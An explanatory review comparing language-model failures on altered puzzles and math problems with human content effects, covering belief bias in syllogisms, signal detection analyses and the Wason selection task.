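# Language model failures on altered puzzles and human content effects in reasoning

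## Altered puzzles, content effects and the question that links them

Large language models are programs that learn to predict what comes next in very large collections of text, and in the process learn to answer questions and work through problems. They solve most well-known puzzles, but when a detail is changed, they sometimes give the answer to the old version. Many researchers take this as a sign that the model was matching patterns all along. Psychologists found something similar in people much earlier, which is that the same logical problem becomes easier or harder depending on what it is about. The two lines of research developed mostly separately, and researchers disagree about whether they describe the same sort of failure.

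In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick by having him leave on Monday. Three days after Friday is Monday, so there is nothing to explain, but the nine models they tested often still supplied tricks for riddles altered in this way.

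The human example is four decades older. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 British undergraduates short passages and asked whether a conclusion necessarily followed. One argument was roughly that nothing addictive is inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises. If some cigarettes were cheap and the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, both premises would be true and the conclusion would be false. Yet 92% of the students accepted conclusions like this one.

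The cigarette argument is a syllogism, with two premises and a conclusion that together relate three categories. A syllogism is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Whether the conclusion is true in the real world has no bearing on validity. With letters in place of the nouns, the argument becomes "no A are B, some C are B, so some A are not C", which is invalid whatever the letters stand for. A reasoner who went by form alone would treat every argument of this form alike, but people's performance varies with the subject matter. This variation is called a content effect. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) measures how much reasoning improves when the content supports the correct inference and how much it suffers when the content conflicts with it.

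Research on models more often uses a perturbation test, which compares accuracy on a known problem with accuracy on an altered version. The two lines of work sometimes overlap. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes one class of failure as performance that looks adequate but is unstable under minor variations, and it lists the content effect among the biases that models share with people.

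### Three kinds of change

"Minor variation" covers at least three different things, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from running them together.

In a same-answer variant, the steps that solved the original still solve the new problem. The experimenter has changed the names or the numbers, or added a remark that makes no difference. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, built such variants from a popular set of grade-school word problems. In one of them Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a little small. Size is irrelevant to a count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Two of the models tested, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B, took away the five small ones and answered 185. (The label "same-answer" refers to the method. With new numbers the final figure changes too, but the route to it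 does not.)

A changed-answer variant looks like the original, but the original's stock answer is wrong for it. Examples include the cowboy who leaves on Monday and a probability problem from Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*. In the original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three of them are picked at random to give a presentation, and the task is to find the chance that the three sit side by side. There are 120 ways to pick three people, and in 10 of them the three are side by side, so the chance is 1/12. In the altered version, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle, which is true of 20 of the 720 possible ordered choices, so the chance is 1/36.

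Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, solved the altered problem in ten of twenty tries. About three of its ten mistakes came from treating the new condition as if it were the old one. These were recall errors, in which the solver gives a familiar problem's stock answer to a variant it does not fit. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) names its collection of altered logic puzzles after this kind of error. The other seven or so mistakes were not recall errors, so a wrong answer to a changed-answer variant is not by itself proof of recall, because the solver may just have found the new problem hard.

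A content swap replaces the subject matter and keeps the logical form. For example, exchanging "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout the syllogism above changes its conclusion to "some cigarettes are not addictive." The argument is still invalid, but its conclusion is now hard to believe, and only 8% of the students in the 1983 experiment accepted conclusions like it.

Psychologists do the same with conditional rules, which have the form "if P, then Q" and are broken only by P without Q. In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, people choose which of four cards they must turn over to find out whether such a rule is false. The rule may link a letter to a number ("if there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other") or require anyone drinking alcohol to be at least 21. The two versions are logically the same problem, but most people find the drinking version much easier.

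A content swap changes a problem's subject but keeps its logic, while a changed-answer variant changes the logic but keeps the subject and wording nearly the same. A solver that relied entirely on what a problem seems to be about would do badly on both, which is one reason to suspect a connection. But most human studies of content effects use content swaps, while most tests of models use same-answer or changed-answer variants, so comparing a famous human result with a famous model result usually means comparing two different manipulations.

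Huang and colleagues wrote both sorts of variant for 279 hard competition problems. The model o1-mini solved 94% of the originals, 95% of the versions that the old method still solved and 78% of the versions it did not. Part of the drop to 78% must be due to difficulty, since the annotators set out to make the method-breaking versions demand more mathematics. Other tests go beyond all three kinds of change and leave the problem with no answer. The four models in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) handled surface changes well but broke down when instructions conflicted or a premise was impossible, a difference that one overall figure for "robustness" would have hidden.

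Whether any of these changes is a fair test depends on distribution shift, the difference between the problems a system learned from and those it is tested on. The cowboy riddle appears widely online with its answer, and the Monday version does not, so a model that had only stored the riddle should get the Monday version wrong. But developers seldom publish their training data, so researchers mostly have to infer how large the shift is, and it can be too small for the test to show anything. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical paper on whether models have minds, points out that a question with only the names changed might reasonably count as one the model has already seen. People also bring past learning to a test, and most adults have met far more rules about drinking ages than about letters on cards.

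### The inference in dispute

The argument that has drawn most attention is that if a model fails on the variant, its success on the original was not reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues set this argument out formally as the "robustness strategy". They compare it to the case of a pupil who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's. The tutor suspects that the pupil may have memorised the answers to reused questions.

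Mirzadeh and colleagues drew a conclusion of this type in 2024, hypothesising that current models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead replicate steps found in their training data. They were struck that scores changed when only the names in a problem were different, which they would not expect of a grade-school student who understood the mathematics. But they tested no students, so they were assuming how students would perform. Their result for models has also been questioned. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined the benchmark, without the proprietary frontier models or any more recent models, and found the effect of the variants statistically insignificant.

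The reply is that people do not reason by this standard either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) collects examples, and the simplest is about even numbers. People can state the rule for telling odd from even, but they are slower to judge that 798 is even, they often call it odd, and many who get it right say it is "less even" than 400. If failing to apply a rule consistently meant that a person lacked it, most adults would lack the concept of an even number.

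Researchers use this reply for different purposes. Grzankowski and colleagues use it to defend the models, arguing that people commit well-documented fallacies without anyone concluding that they cannot reason, so isolated failures should not settle the matter for machines either. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that everyday human reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching, and that it was a mistake to suppose people had something purer. Accepting their view means giving up much of the ordinary picture of human reasoning, which the first argument leaves intact.

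Both versions require human and model failures to be alike in the relevant respect, and the fact that everybody makes mistakes does not show that they are. The failures differ only in degree if the same sort of process produces both and one solver just fails more often or after a smaller change. They differ in kind if different processes happen to produce similar wrong answers. Song and colleagues allow for both possibilities, attributing some of the models' failures to a lack of basic abilities that people have, and others to biases that models copy from people.

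### Five tests of sameness in kind

The easiest thing to check is whether the effect runs in the same direction in people and models. Similar average scores don't show this, because two groups can get similar averages while failing on opposite halves of a test. In the altered-riddle comparison, models averaged 67.9% and people 65.8%, but models did better on the genuine riddles and people did better on the altered ones. For content swaps, the check is whether believable content pushes people and models towards the same answer.

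If people and models share a weakness, they should also tend to fail on the same problems. Some overlap will appear anyway, because some problems are hard for any solver. Lampinen and colleagues therefore compare accuracy problem by problem while holding constant whether the content supported the logic, and Studdiford and Lupyan check that the match remains after controlling for how common the wording is.

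Does the failure go away with more time or more steps? For a model, extra steps usually mean writing out intermediate reasoning before answering, which is known as chain of thought or thinking mode. If the failure then disappears, the model probably had the ability but didn't show it in its quick answer. Linguists and psychologists distinguish between competence, what a system can do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models with thinking mode off, so their result concerns quick answers only. For humans, a preprint of *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) reports that people who spent longer on the four-card problem did better. However, those people may differ from the rest in other ways, and nobody knows how much generated text is equivalent to a minute of human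 thought.

A wrong answer may also come from reading the question differently, even if the reasoning that follows is sound. The student who accepts the cigarette argument might be judging whether the conclusion is consistent with the premises, when the experimenter asked whether it must follow from them. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* reviews a long-standing family of theories of this kind under the name "misinterpreted necessity". They hold that belief affects people's answers only after they have reached a conclusion that the premises allow but don't require. Evans and colleagues had told their students to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely but doesn't rule it out.

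Models can also make mistakes that are closer to failures of perception than of logic. They have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", which Grzankowski and colleagues attribute to the way text enters the system, in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" instead of letters. The kiwi problem is a less certain case, because a child might well suppose that a teacher who mentions the small kiwis wants them left out.

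The cause of a failure is the hardest thing to establish, and it matters most in deciding whether the models' failures are the same kind as people's. Models and people can make the same errors on the same items for different reasons. Song and colleagues trace the models' biases partly to training text that reflects human mistakes, and a model could in principle learn a pattern of human error from that text without sharing whatever produces the error in people. Researchers can look for the responsible components in a model and interfere with them, as Studdiford and Lupyan do with individual artificial neurons, but with people they have to rely on response times, patterns of error and what people say about their own thinking. Evans and colleagues recorded their students' explanations and judged that some reflected real reasoning from the premises, while others rationalised a decision the students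 had already made based on belief.

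## Human experiments on belief and logical validity

The cigarette argument comes from the first of three experiments that Evans and colleagues published together in 1983. Psychologists had reported since the 1920s that people favour arguments whose conclusions they already believe, but much of the early work was weak because some studies used badly worded problems and others had the same people rate believability and validity in one sitting. Another possible explanation was that belief had little effect, and people instead misread "all A are B" as also meaning "all B are A", then reasoned correctly from the wrong premise.

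Evans and colleagues ruled this out by using only premises that mean the same thing when reversed. For example, if no cigarettes are cheap, then no cheap things are cigarettes, so reversing the premise would not lead a student to a wrong answer.

### The 1983 design and results

Each argument was valid or invalid, and its conclusion was believable or unbelievable, which makes four kinds. The premises "no cigarettes are inexpensive" and "some addictive things are inexpensive" imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because the inexpensive addictive things cannot be cigarettes. This argument is valid and its conclusion is believable. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout keeps the argument valid but gives the unbelievable conclusion that some cigarettes are not addictive. Pairing each conclusion with the other argument's premises produces the two invalid kinds.

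In the first experiment, every student judged one argument of each kind, each on a different topic and within a passage of about 80 words. The second experiment tested whether the passages, or having to explain their answers, had caused the effect. Some students saw the premises without a passage and others gave no explanations, and the results hardly changed. In the third experiment, the experimenters rearranged the terms so that students couldn't identify the valid arguments from the position of the word "some". They also told students twice to answer "yes" if and only if the conclusion followed.

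The table gives the percentage of students who accepted each kind of argument. The bottom row gives the pooled figures for the three experiments, which come from Evans's later textbook chapter, *Deductive Reasoning*.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Second (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
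| Third (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |
| All three | 89 | 56 | 71 | 10 |

Students accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones, and more believable conclusions than unbelievable ones. The two effects also interacted. In the pooled figures, validity raised acceptance by 46 percentage points for unbelievable conclusions but only 18 for believable ones. People seem to reason better about conclusions they doubt.

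### Explanations of the interaction

One explanation is that people accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call this selective scrutiny in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. People similarly look for flaws in the methods of a study when they dislike its findings. The main alternative, misinterpreted necessity, is that people rely on belief only when the premises leave the conclusion undecided, as in the invalid cigarette argument. The premises of a valid argument do decide the conclusion, so belief and logic conflict more sharply when that conclusion is unbelievable.

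Evans and colleagues also considered whether their materials were unbalanced. A separate group had rated the believable conclusions near the top of a seven-point scale, but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle. The believable conclusions might therefore have raised acceptance more than the unbelievable ones lowered it. Later evidence does not fit well with this as a general explanation. Evans, Handley and Harper, in *Necessity, possibility and belief*, compared both kinds of conclusion with neutral ones and found a marked tendency to reject the unbelievable ones, with some extra acceptance of the believable ones.

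Forty-eight students thought aloud while solving the problems. If selective scrutiny were right, those who started from the conclusion should have gone on to the premises much more often when they found the conclusion unbelievable. They did so only slightly more often. The share of answers that mentioned the conclusion and neither premise was 43% for believable conclusions and 38% for unbelievable ones. Even students who worked forward from the premises sided with belief on 54% of the invalid, believable problems, against 30% of the valid, unbelievable ones. So students who tried to reason from the premises still relied on belief, and did so more when the premises left the question open. That fits misinterpreted necessity better, although Evans and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of the lopsided materials.

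Researchers have since proposed many more theories, several of which Dries Trippas and colleagues review in their 2018 meta-analysis, *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*. In mental-model theory, people picture a situation in which the premises hold, and go looking for a counterexample mainly when they find the conclusion hard to believe. Selective processing theory is similar, but people look for supporting cases when they believe the conclusion and for refuting cases when they don't. A valid argument has no refuting case to find, so the difference in search matters mostly for invalid arguments. Nearly all of these theories imply that people are better at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion is unbelievable. (Transitive-chain theory, on which unbelievable material is harder to hold in mind, implies the reverse.)

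### Separating discriminability from response bias

Acceptance rates depend both on how well someone tells valid arguments from invalid ones, called discriminability, and on how readily they say "valid" at all, called response bias. A student who says "valid" to almost everything will accept nearly all the valid arguments without being any good at logic. Researchers estimate each factor with signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study perception and memory.

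The theory assumes that each argument seems to the reasoner to have a certain strength. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but strength varies from one argument to the next, so the strengths of valid and invalid arguments form two overlapping bell curves. The reasoner sets a threshold and calls any argument above it valid. The hit rate, H, is the proportion of valid arguments above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the proportion of invalid arguments above it.

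The simplest version gives the two curves the same spread and uses their standard deviation as the unit of length. Each rate then fixes a distance. If 89% of valid arguments lie above the threshold, the centre of the valid curve must be 1.227 standard deviations above it, because 89% of a bell curve lies above a point that far below its centre. Statisticians write this conversion as z, so z(0.89) = 1.227. A rate of 50% converts to zero, and lower rates give negative values. Two formulas follow:

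- discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The second is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. The pooled rates from 1983 give these values:

| Conclusion | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 0.89 | 0.71 | 1.227 | 0.553 | 0.67 | −0.89 |
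| Unbelievable | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.151 | −1.282 | 1.43 | +0.57 |

A discriminability of zero means valid and invalid arguments seem equally strong. At 0.67, the average valid argument seems two-thirds of a standard deviation stronger than the average invalid one. Someone at that level who had to pick the valid argument from a pair containing one of each would be right about 68% of the time, compared with about 84% at 1.43.

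The negative criterion for believable conclusions means that the threshold lies well below the midpoint, so students accept even rather weak arguments. For unbelievable conclusions the threshold lies above the midpoint, and an argument has to look strong to be accepted. The two thresholds differ by almost one and a half standard deviations. With the lower discriminability of 0.67 and a threshold exactly at the midpoint, a reasoner would accept 63% of valid and 37% of invalid arguments, whereas the students accepted 89% and 71% when the conclusions were believable.

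### The dispute over what belief changes

On this calculation, belief alters both reasoning ability and response bias. Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued in 2010 that it alters only response bias, and that the apparent difference in reasoning ability came from how psychologists measured it. Psychologists usually subtracted the false-alarm rate from the hit rate and compared the results for believable and unbelievable conclusions. Hayes, Heit and Rotello (2014), in *Memory, reasoning, and categorization*, point out that subtraction works only if the two rates rise together in a straight line, and that in memory research they rarely do.

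A reasoner with a discriminability of 1 and a threshold at the midpoint accepts 69% of valid and 31% of invalid arguments, a gap of 38 percentage points. If the reasoner lowers the threshold by one standard deviation, the rates rise to 93% and 69%, and the gap shrinks to 24 points. The gap shrinks because acceptance of valid arguments approaches 100%, so subtracting the rates would wrongly suggest a loss of ability when ability hasn't changed.

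Dube and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each answer, which shows what would happen at several thresholds. A researcher can count only the most confident "valid" answers as acceptances, then add the less confident ones step by step, plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate each time. Conditions with equal discriminability fall on a single curve, called the receiver operating characteristic, and the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions did so. *The neural correlates of belief bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) gives the overall rates from one of the experiments. People accepted 86% of valid and 61% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and 68% and 32% with unbelievable ones. The gaps are 25 and 36 points, but the formula above gives discriminabilities of 0.80 and 0.94, which are much closer.

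If Dube and colleagues were right, most theories of belief bias had been explaining an effect that did not exist. The large gap between 0.67 and 1.43 in the 1983 figures is evidence against their view if the two bell curves have equal spread, as that calculation assumed. But if valid arguments varied about 1.7 times as much in apparent strength as invalid ones, a single curve would pass through both pairs of rates, and there would be no difference in ability. Two pairs of rates are not enough to tell which is correct, so Dube and colleagues wanted confidence ratings.

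Trippas and colleagues collected the raw answers from 22 datasets with such ratings, covering 993 people. They fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between individuals, studies and forms of syllogism, because averaging over different people can mislead. For example, two people might each have a discriminability of 1, one with a strict threshold (31% hits, 7% false alarms) and the other with a lenient one (84% and 50%). Their average rates, 57% and 28%, give a discriminability of only 0.76.

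Discriminability was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, with almost completely overlapping margins of error. Dube and colleagues were therefore right that, on average, belief does not affect discriminability. But the meta-analysis did not support their case against the simple formula, because the spreads of the two curves were nearly equal, with ratios of 1.06 and 1.09. When Trippas and colleagues deliberately pooled participants, as earlier work had done, the ratio for unbelievable conclusions rose to 1.21, so averaging probably produced the unequal spreads in the earlier work.

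This makes unequal spread a less likely explanation of the 1983 gap. Averaging could still explain part of the gap, because the percentages pool answers from whole groups of students, who judged four or eight problems each. If the students' thresholds varied more for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, pooling would have lowered the figure for believable conclusions more.

The lack of an average difference may also hide two opposite patterns. Trippas and colleagues had Cognitive Reflection Test scores for 182 people in the largest study. The test has three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days, and people must work out how long 5 workers need to make 5 widgets. The tempting answer is 5 days, but the right answer is 100. The 111 people who solved at least one problem had a discriminability of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions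 and 0.91 for believable ones. For the 71 who solved none, discriminability was 0.49 and 0.55, respectively. So the old theories may describe reflective people fairly well and others badly, though this rests on one study and a rough division into two groups.

Another way to remove response bias is to show people two syllogisms and ask which is valid, because a general tendency to say "valid" doesn't help them choose. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* reports no belief bias when people saw both syllogisms at once, but greater accuracy with unbelievable conclusions when they could view only one set of premises at a time. It interprets the second result as support for an effect of belief on the quality of reasoning, and suggests that whether this effect appears depends on how people have to do the task.

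The phrase "response bias" is also problematic because the evidence that both conditions lie on one curve is equally consistent with two explanations. People may set a lower threshold for accepting believable conclusions, or believable arguments, valid and invalid alike, may seem stronger to them. In the second case, belief affects how people see the argument and not just how they answer. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to distinguish these explanations by giving 40 students only believable conclusions and 39 others only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if belief changed apparent strength, each group would set its threshold to suit the arguments it saw, and the two groups' acceptance rates would match. Instead, students given believable conclusions accepted 82% of valid and 58% of invalid arguments, while those given unbelievable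 conclusions accepted 75% and 34%.

Stephens and colleagues concluded that the threshold moves. Their test depends on people adjusting to what they are shown, but students might instead bring a fixed standard from everyday life. The result for discriminability also depends on the model. Stephens and colleagues found no difference between the groups using a model that included the confidence ratings, whereas the simple formula gives discriminability values of 0.71 and 1.09 for the same acceptance rates.

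A shift in people's threshold for saying "valid" can also look like an effect of conflict between belief and logic. Researchers often compare accuracy on problems where belief and logic agree with accuracy where they disagree. Rotello and Heit show algebraically that accuracy will be higher on the problems where they agree whenever people say "valid" more often to believable conclusions, even if people are no better or worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. They found the same pattern in problems with no believable content. One group was told that 85% of the arguments were valid and another that only 15% were, when half were valid for both groups. Treating the first group's answers as answers to believable problems gave an accuracy of 74% for "agreement" and 44% for "conflict". Lampinen and colleagues' measure for language models is a comparison of this kind, so it needs the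 same caution.

### Time pressure, ability and training

Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) found that a ten-second limit increased belief bias and led to fewer logically correct answers. They had expected this because they thought that quick responses based on belief compete with slower analysis. Later results are mixed. Shubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) cite one study in which shorter presentation did not increase belief bias and another in which extra time may have increased it. Thompson (2018) describes people giving answers consistent with logic under a very tight deadline.

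Those fast, logical answers came from a different task, which included arguments from "if" statements. Some inferences of that kind are very easy. According to Evans, almost everyone infers a 3 when told that a card with a B on one side always has a 3 on the other, and that a particular card shows a B. Ten seconds may well be enough for that inference but too few for the cigarette argument. Time pressure probably makes belief bias worse on hard syllogisms, but the evidence does not support a general rule that belief-based answers come faster than logical ones.

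Belief bias also varies between people. *When logic and belief collide* (Stupple, Ball and colleagues, 2011) grouped participants by how logically they answered, and the group with the poorest logic and strongest belief bias responded quickly. In the first experiment of *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016), the 157 participants were slower and less accurate when validity and believability conflicted. The slowing suggests that they did not look only at the conclusion, because then they would have had no conflict to notice.

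Higher cognitive ability does not generally protect people from belief bias. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, reviews evidence that tests can reliably measure a person's belief bias, but that performance on bias tasks correlates only moderately with ability. Higher ability may even increase one part of the effect. In a 2013 study that Rotello and Heit summarise, believability affected accuracy, not just response bias, among people of higher ability who worked on complex syllogisms with unlimited time. This matches the pattern in the reflection scores.

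The experiments are less informative about training, because researchers who study deduction usually want to know how people reason without formal training in logic and so exclude anyone who has it. They have varied the instructions more often. In the third experiment of 1983, which used firmer wording, students accepted 67% of invalid, believable arguments, compared with 66% in the second. Telling those students more clearly what "follows" means therefore made little difference, though a course in logic might do more.

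### Logical ability in people who show belief bias

Belief sometimes helps people recognize invalid arguments. Evans gives the example of arguing from "all A are B" and "all B are C" to "all C are A", which 77% of university students in one study accepted. The argument is invalid, but people have no beliefs about the letters that would alert them to this. Anyone who replaces the letters with Alsatians, dogs and mammals can see the mistake, because the argument would then prove that all mammals are Alsatians.

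Some psychologists doubt that belief and logic should be treated as opposites. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues note in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* that theories of reasoning under uncertainty extend logic to degrees of belief, so using one's beliefs does not necessarily violate logic. Under the stricter 1983 instructions, students had to assume that the premises were true and judge only what followed. By that standard, accepting the cigarette argument is a mistake, even if the habit of relying on beliefs serves people well elsewhere.

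Students who made this mistake still had a modest ability to judge validity. When Trippas and colleagues removed the influence of belief by using letters, people picked the valid syllogism out of four 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Whether an experiment detects this ability can depend on the problems chosen. In the first 1983 experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they followed from the premises. When the conclusions were unbelievable, the same students accepted valid arguments nearly six times as often as invalid ones.

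## Human experiments with the four-card selection task

Wason's selection task (1966) has people choose the evidence they would need to test a rule, rather than judge a finished argument as in the syllogism experiments. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, counted more than 300 published experiments and at least 15 theories of the results, a number they found embarrassing for cognitive science. Their fuller review, *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses* (2018), discusses each theory in turn.

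### The task and the usual answers

Every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Four of them lie on a table, showing A, K, 2 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. People must pick the cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

Only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule, so each card can be checked against that:

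- The A might have an odd number on the back, so it needs turning.
- The K is a consonant, and the rule makes no claim about consonants.
- The 2 fits the rule whether the back shows a vowel or a consonant.
- The 7 might have a vowel on the back, so it needs turning.

The correct choice is A and 7. For any rule of the form "if P, then Q", it is the P card and the not-Q card.

Few people choose these two. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, give the figures from the early studies: 46% of people chose A and 2, 33% chose A alone, 7% chose A, 2 and 7, and 4% gave the correct answer. They also pooled 34 later and earlier runs of the abstract task, with 845 people in all. On average 89% picked the P card, 62% the Q card, 25% the not-Q card and 16% the not-P card. So people nearly always see the point of turning the A, and what they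 miss is the 7. (Many of those who did pick the not-Q card picked others with it, which is why the success rate is so much lower than 25%.)

Hints help less than one would expect. In a 1969 study, Wason questioned people about their choices and finally turned over the not-Q card to show them a P on the back. Fewer than half then chose correctly.

### Matching bias

One explanation for the popular answer is that people choose the cards the rule mentions, a habit Jonathan Evans named matching bias. He and a colleague tested it in 1973 by putting "not" into the rule. For example, a card with an A and a 2 would break the rule "if there is an A on one side, then there is not a 2 on the other". The correct choice is therefore A and 2, which people already tend to choose.

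As expected, people did better with the negative rule. In the experiments that Oaksford and Chater pooled, an average of 14.8 people per experiment chose the number card that could break the negative rule, compared with 6.3 for the ordinary rule. The word "not" probably didn't make people more logical, because the same habit that gives the wrong answer for the ordinary rule happens to give the right answer for the negative one.

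Matching mainly affects the choice between the two number cards. Of the letter cards, people mostly pick the one that makes the "if" part true, whether or not the rule names it. Some matching may come from unclear wording. "Not an A" is meant to refer to the K, but the 2 and the 7 are not A's either. When Oaksford and Keith Stenning removed this ambiguity in 1992, matching disappeared.

### Realistic rules that helped and rules that did not

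Psychologists at first blamed people's poor performance on the task's abstract material. In 1971, Wason and Diana Shapiro found that people did better with the rule "every time I go to Manchester I travel by car". A year later, a team including Philip Johnson-Laird also found that people did better when they played postal workers checking that sealed letters carried a 50-lira stamp.

The effect then proved hard to reproduce. In 1979, Ken Manktelow and Evans tested the rule "if I eat haddock, then I drink gin" and found no improvement over the abstract task (Valiña and Martín, 2016, *The Influence of Semantic and Pragmatic Factors in Wason's Selection Task*). Richard Griggs and James Cox tried the travel and postage rules on American students and could not repeat the earlier results with either, according to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*.

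Griggs and Cox did find a rule that most people tested correctly. In their 1982 experiment, people imagined being police officers enforcing a rule that beer drinkers must be over 19. The cards stood for a beer drinker, someone with a soft drink, someone old enough and someone too young. According to Nautilus, 75% correctly checked the beer drinker and the under-age person. Oaksford and Chater's table of results for the abstract trials in the same paper shows that people picked the not-Q card in only 16 of 72 cases. A correct answer has to include that card, so at most 22% of those answers were correct.

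Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, counted 19 experiments that used realistic rules about things like food, travel and school. Three had a substantial effect, two had a weak one and 14 had none. Sixteen others used rules like the drinking rule, about who may have a benefit and what they must do to get it, and all 16 had a substantial effect. Ten of those 16 were replications by Griggs and Cox, so the evidence is less varied than the count suggests. The drinking rule is no more realistic than the rules about food, so something else about it must make it easy.

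### Memories, permissions and cheaters

Griggs and Cox thought memory explained why students in Florida did well with the drinking-age rule. The students knew the law and had met people who broke it, so they could recall a counterexample without working one out. Memory might also explain the mixed results with travel rules. Students in London may often have gone to Manchester by train, while those in Plymouth, much further away, probably had not. But this explanation came after the results, and it implies that an unfamiliar rule should never improve performance.

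Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak showed in 1985 that explaining the purpose of an unfamiliar rule could improve performance on the task. Their participants played immigration officials checking that if a form said "ENTERING" on one side, the other side included cholera in a list of diseases. Few people could have remembered anyone breaking this rule. They chose the correct cards more often when they were told that the list showed inoculations and that the rule was meant to protect passengers from the disease than when they were given no explanation.

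Cheng and Holyoak proposed that people learn general patterns for dealing with permission, called pragmatic reasoning schemas. The permission schema has four rules:

1. If the action is to be taken, the precondition must be satisfied.
2. If the action is not to be taken, the precondition need not be satisfied.
3. If the precondition is satisfied, the action may be taken.
4. If the precondition is not satisfied, the action must not be taken.

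With the drinking law, the first rule calls for checking the beer drinker and the fourth for checking the under-age person. The other two rules imply that nobody needs to check the person with the soft drink or the person who is old enough. *Evoking the Permission Schema* (Kroger, Cheng and Holyoak, 1993) describes such rules as more specific than logic and more general than stored cases. A permission rule with no concrete content also improved performance, which memory of particular cases can't explain. In other work, Cheng and Holyoak found that teaching people about obligations helped them with the selection task, while teaching them formal rules of inference did not.

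Noveck and O'Brien (1996) point out in *To What Extent Do Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas Affect Performance on Wason's Selection Task?* that Cheng and Holyoak's contentless permission problem had extra features that Wason's standard problem lacked. The two problems therefore differed in more than the type of rule, which makes the contentless permission rule weaker evidence than it looks.

Cosmides proposed a narrower and bolder theory. She argued that cooperation could only have evolved among people who could spot cheats, so natural selection had given the mind specialised procedures for finding anyone who takes a benefit without meeting the condition attached to it. One of her rules, set in an imaginary tribe, was that any man who eats cassava root must have a tattooed face. Cassava was a rare aphrodisiac reserved for married men, who had the tattoos. Someone looking for cheats would turn over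 the cards for the man eating cassava and the man with no tattoo, which are also the logically correct choices.

To separate cheat detection from logic, she reversed such rules. Logically, only a tattooed man who does not eat cassava root breaks the rule "If a man has a tattoo, then he eats cassava root." But the cheat is still the man who eats it without a tattoo. People given reversed rules still chose the cards that could expose a cheat, which was logically wrong. This suggests that those who succeed on ordinary versions may not be applying logic there either.

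The reversal does not favour Cosmides over Cheng and Holyoak. A rule that married men may eat cassava can also evoke the permission schema, which would lead people to choose the same two cards. Both theories also address point of view. In 1991, Manktelow and David Over used a mother's rule that her child may play outside if he tidies his room. People who took the mother's side checked for a child who had gone out without tidying, and people who took the child's side checked for a mother who had kept her child in after he tidied. Holyoak and Cheng (1995), in *Pragmatic Reasoning With a Point of View*, explain this kind of switch with schemas for rights and duties.

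The cholera rule is a better test because it improves performance even though, as Cheng and Holyoak (1989) argue, it involves no exchange. A passenger who gets inoculated is taking a precaution, not paying the immigration officer. Cosmides still counts the rule as a social contract because the passenger must meet a requirement to enter. If any requirement can count as a cost, her theory becomes hard to distinguish from a theory of permission. Later studies also found effects of point of view with causal rules, which involve neither permission nor cheating, and this is a problem for both theories as general explanations.

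### Relevance and counterexamples

Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto offered a more general account in 1995. In their view, people do little deliberate reasoning about the cards, but form an impression of which ones matter while working out what the experimenter means. That impression depends on how much effort a thought takes and how much seems to follow from it. "If P, then Q" normally makes people think of cases with both P and Q. On this account, people should choose the correct cards when the task makes cases of P without Q easy to picture and worth finding.

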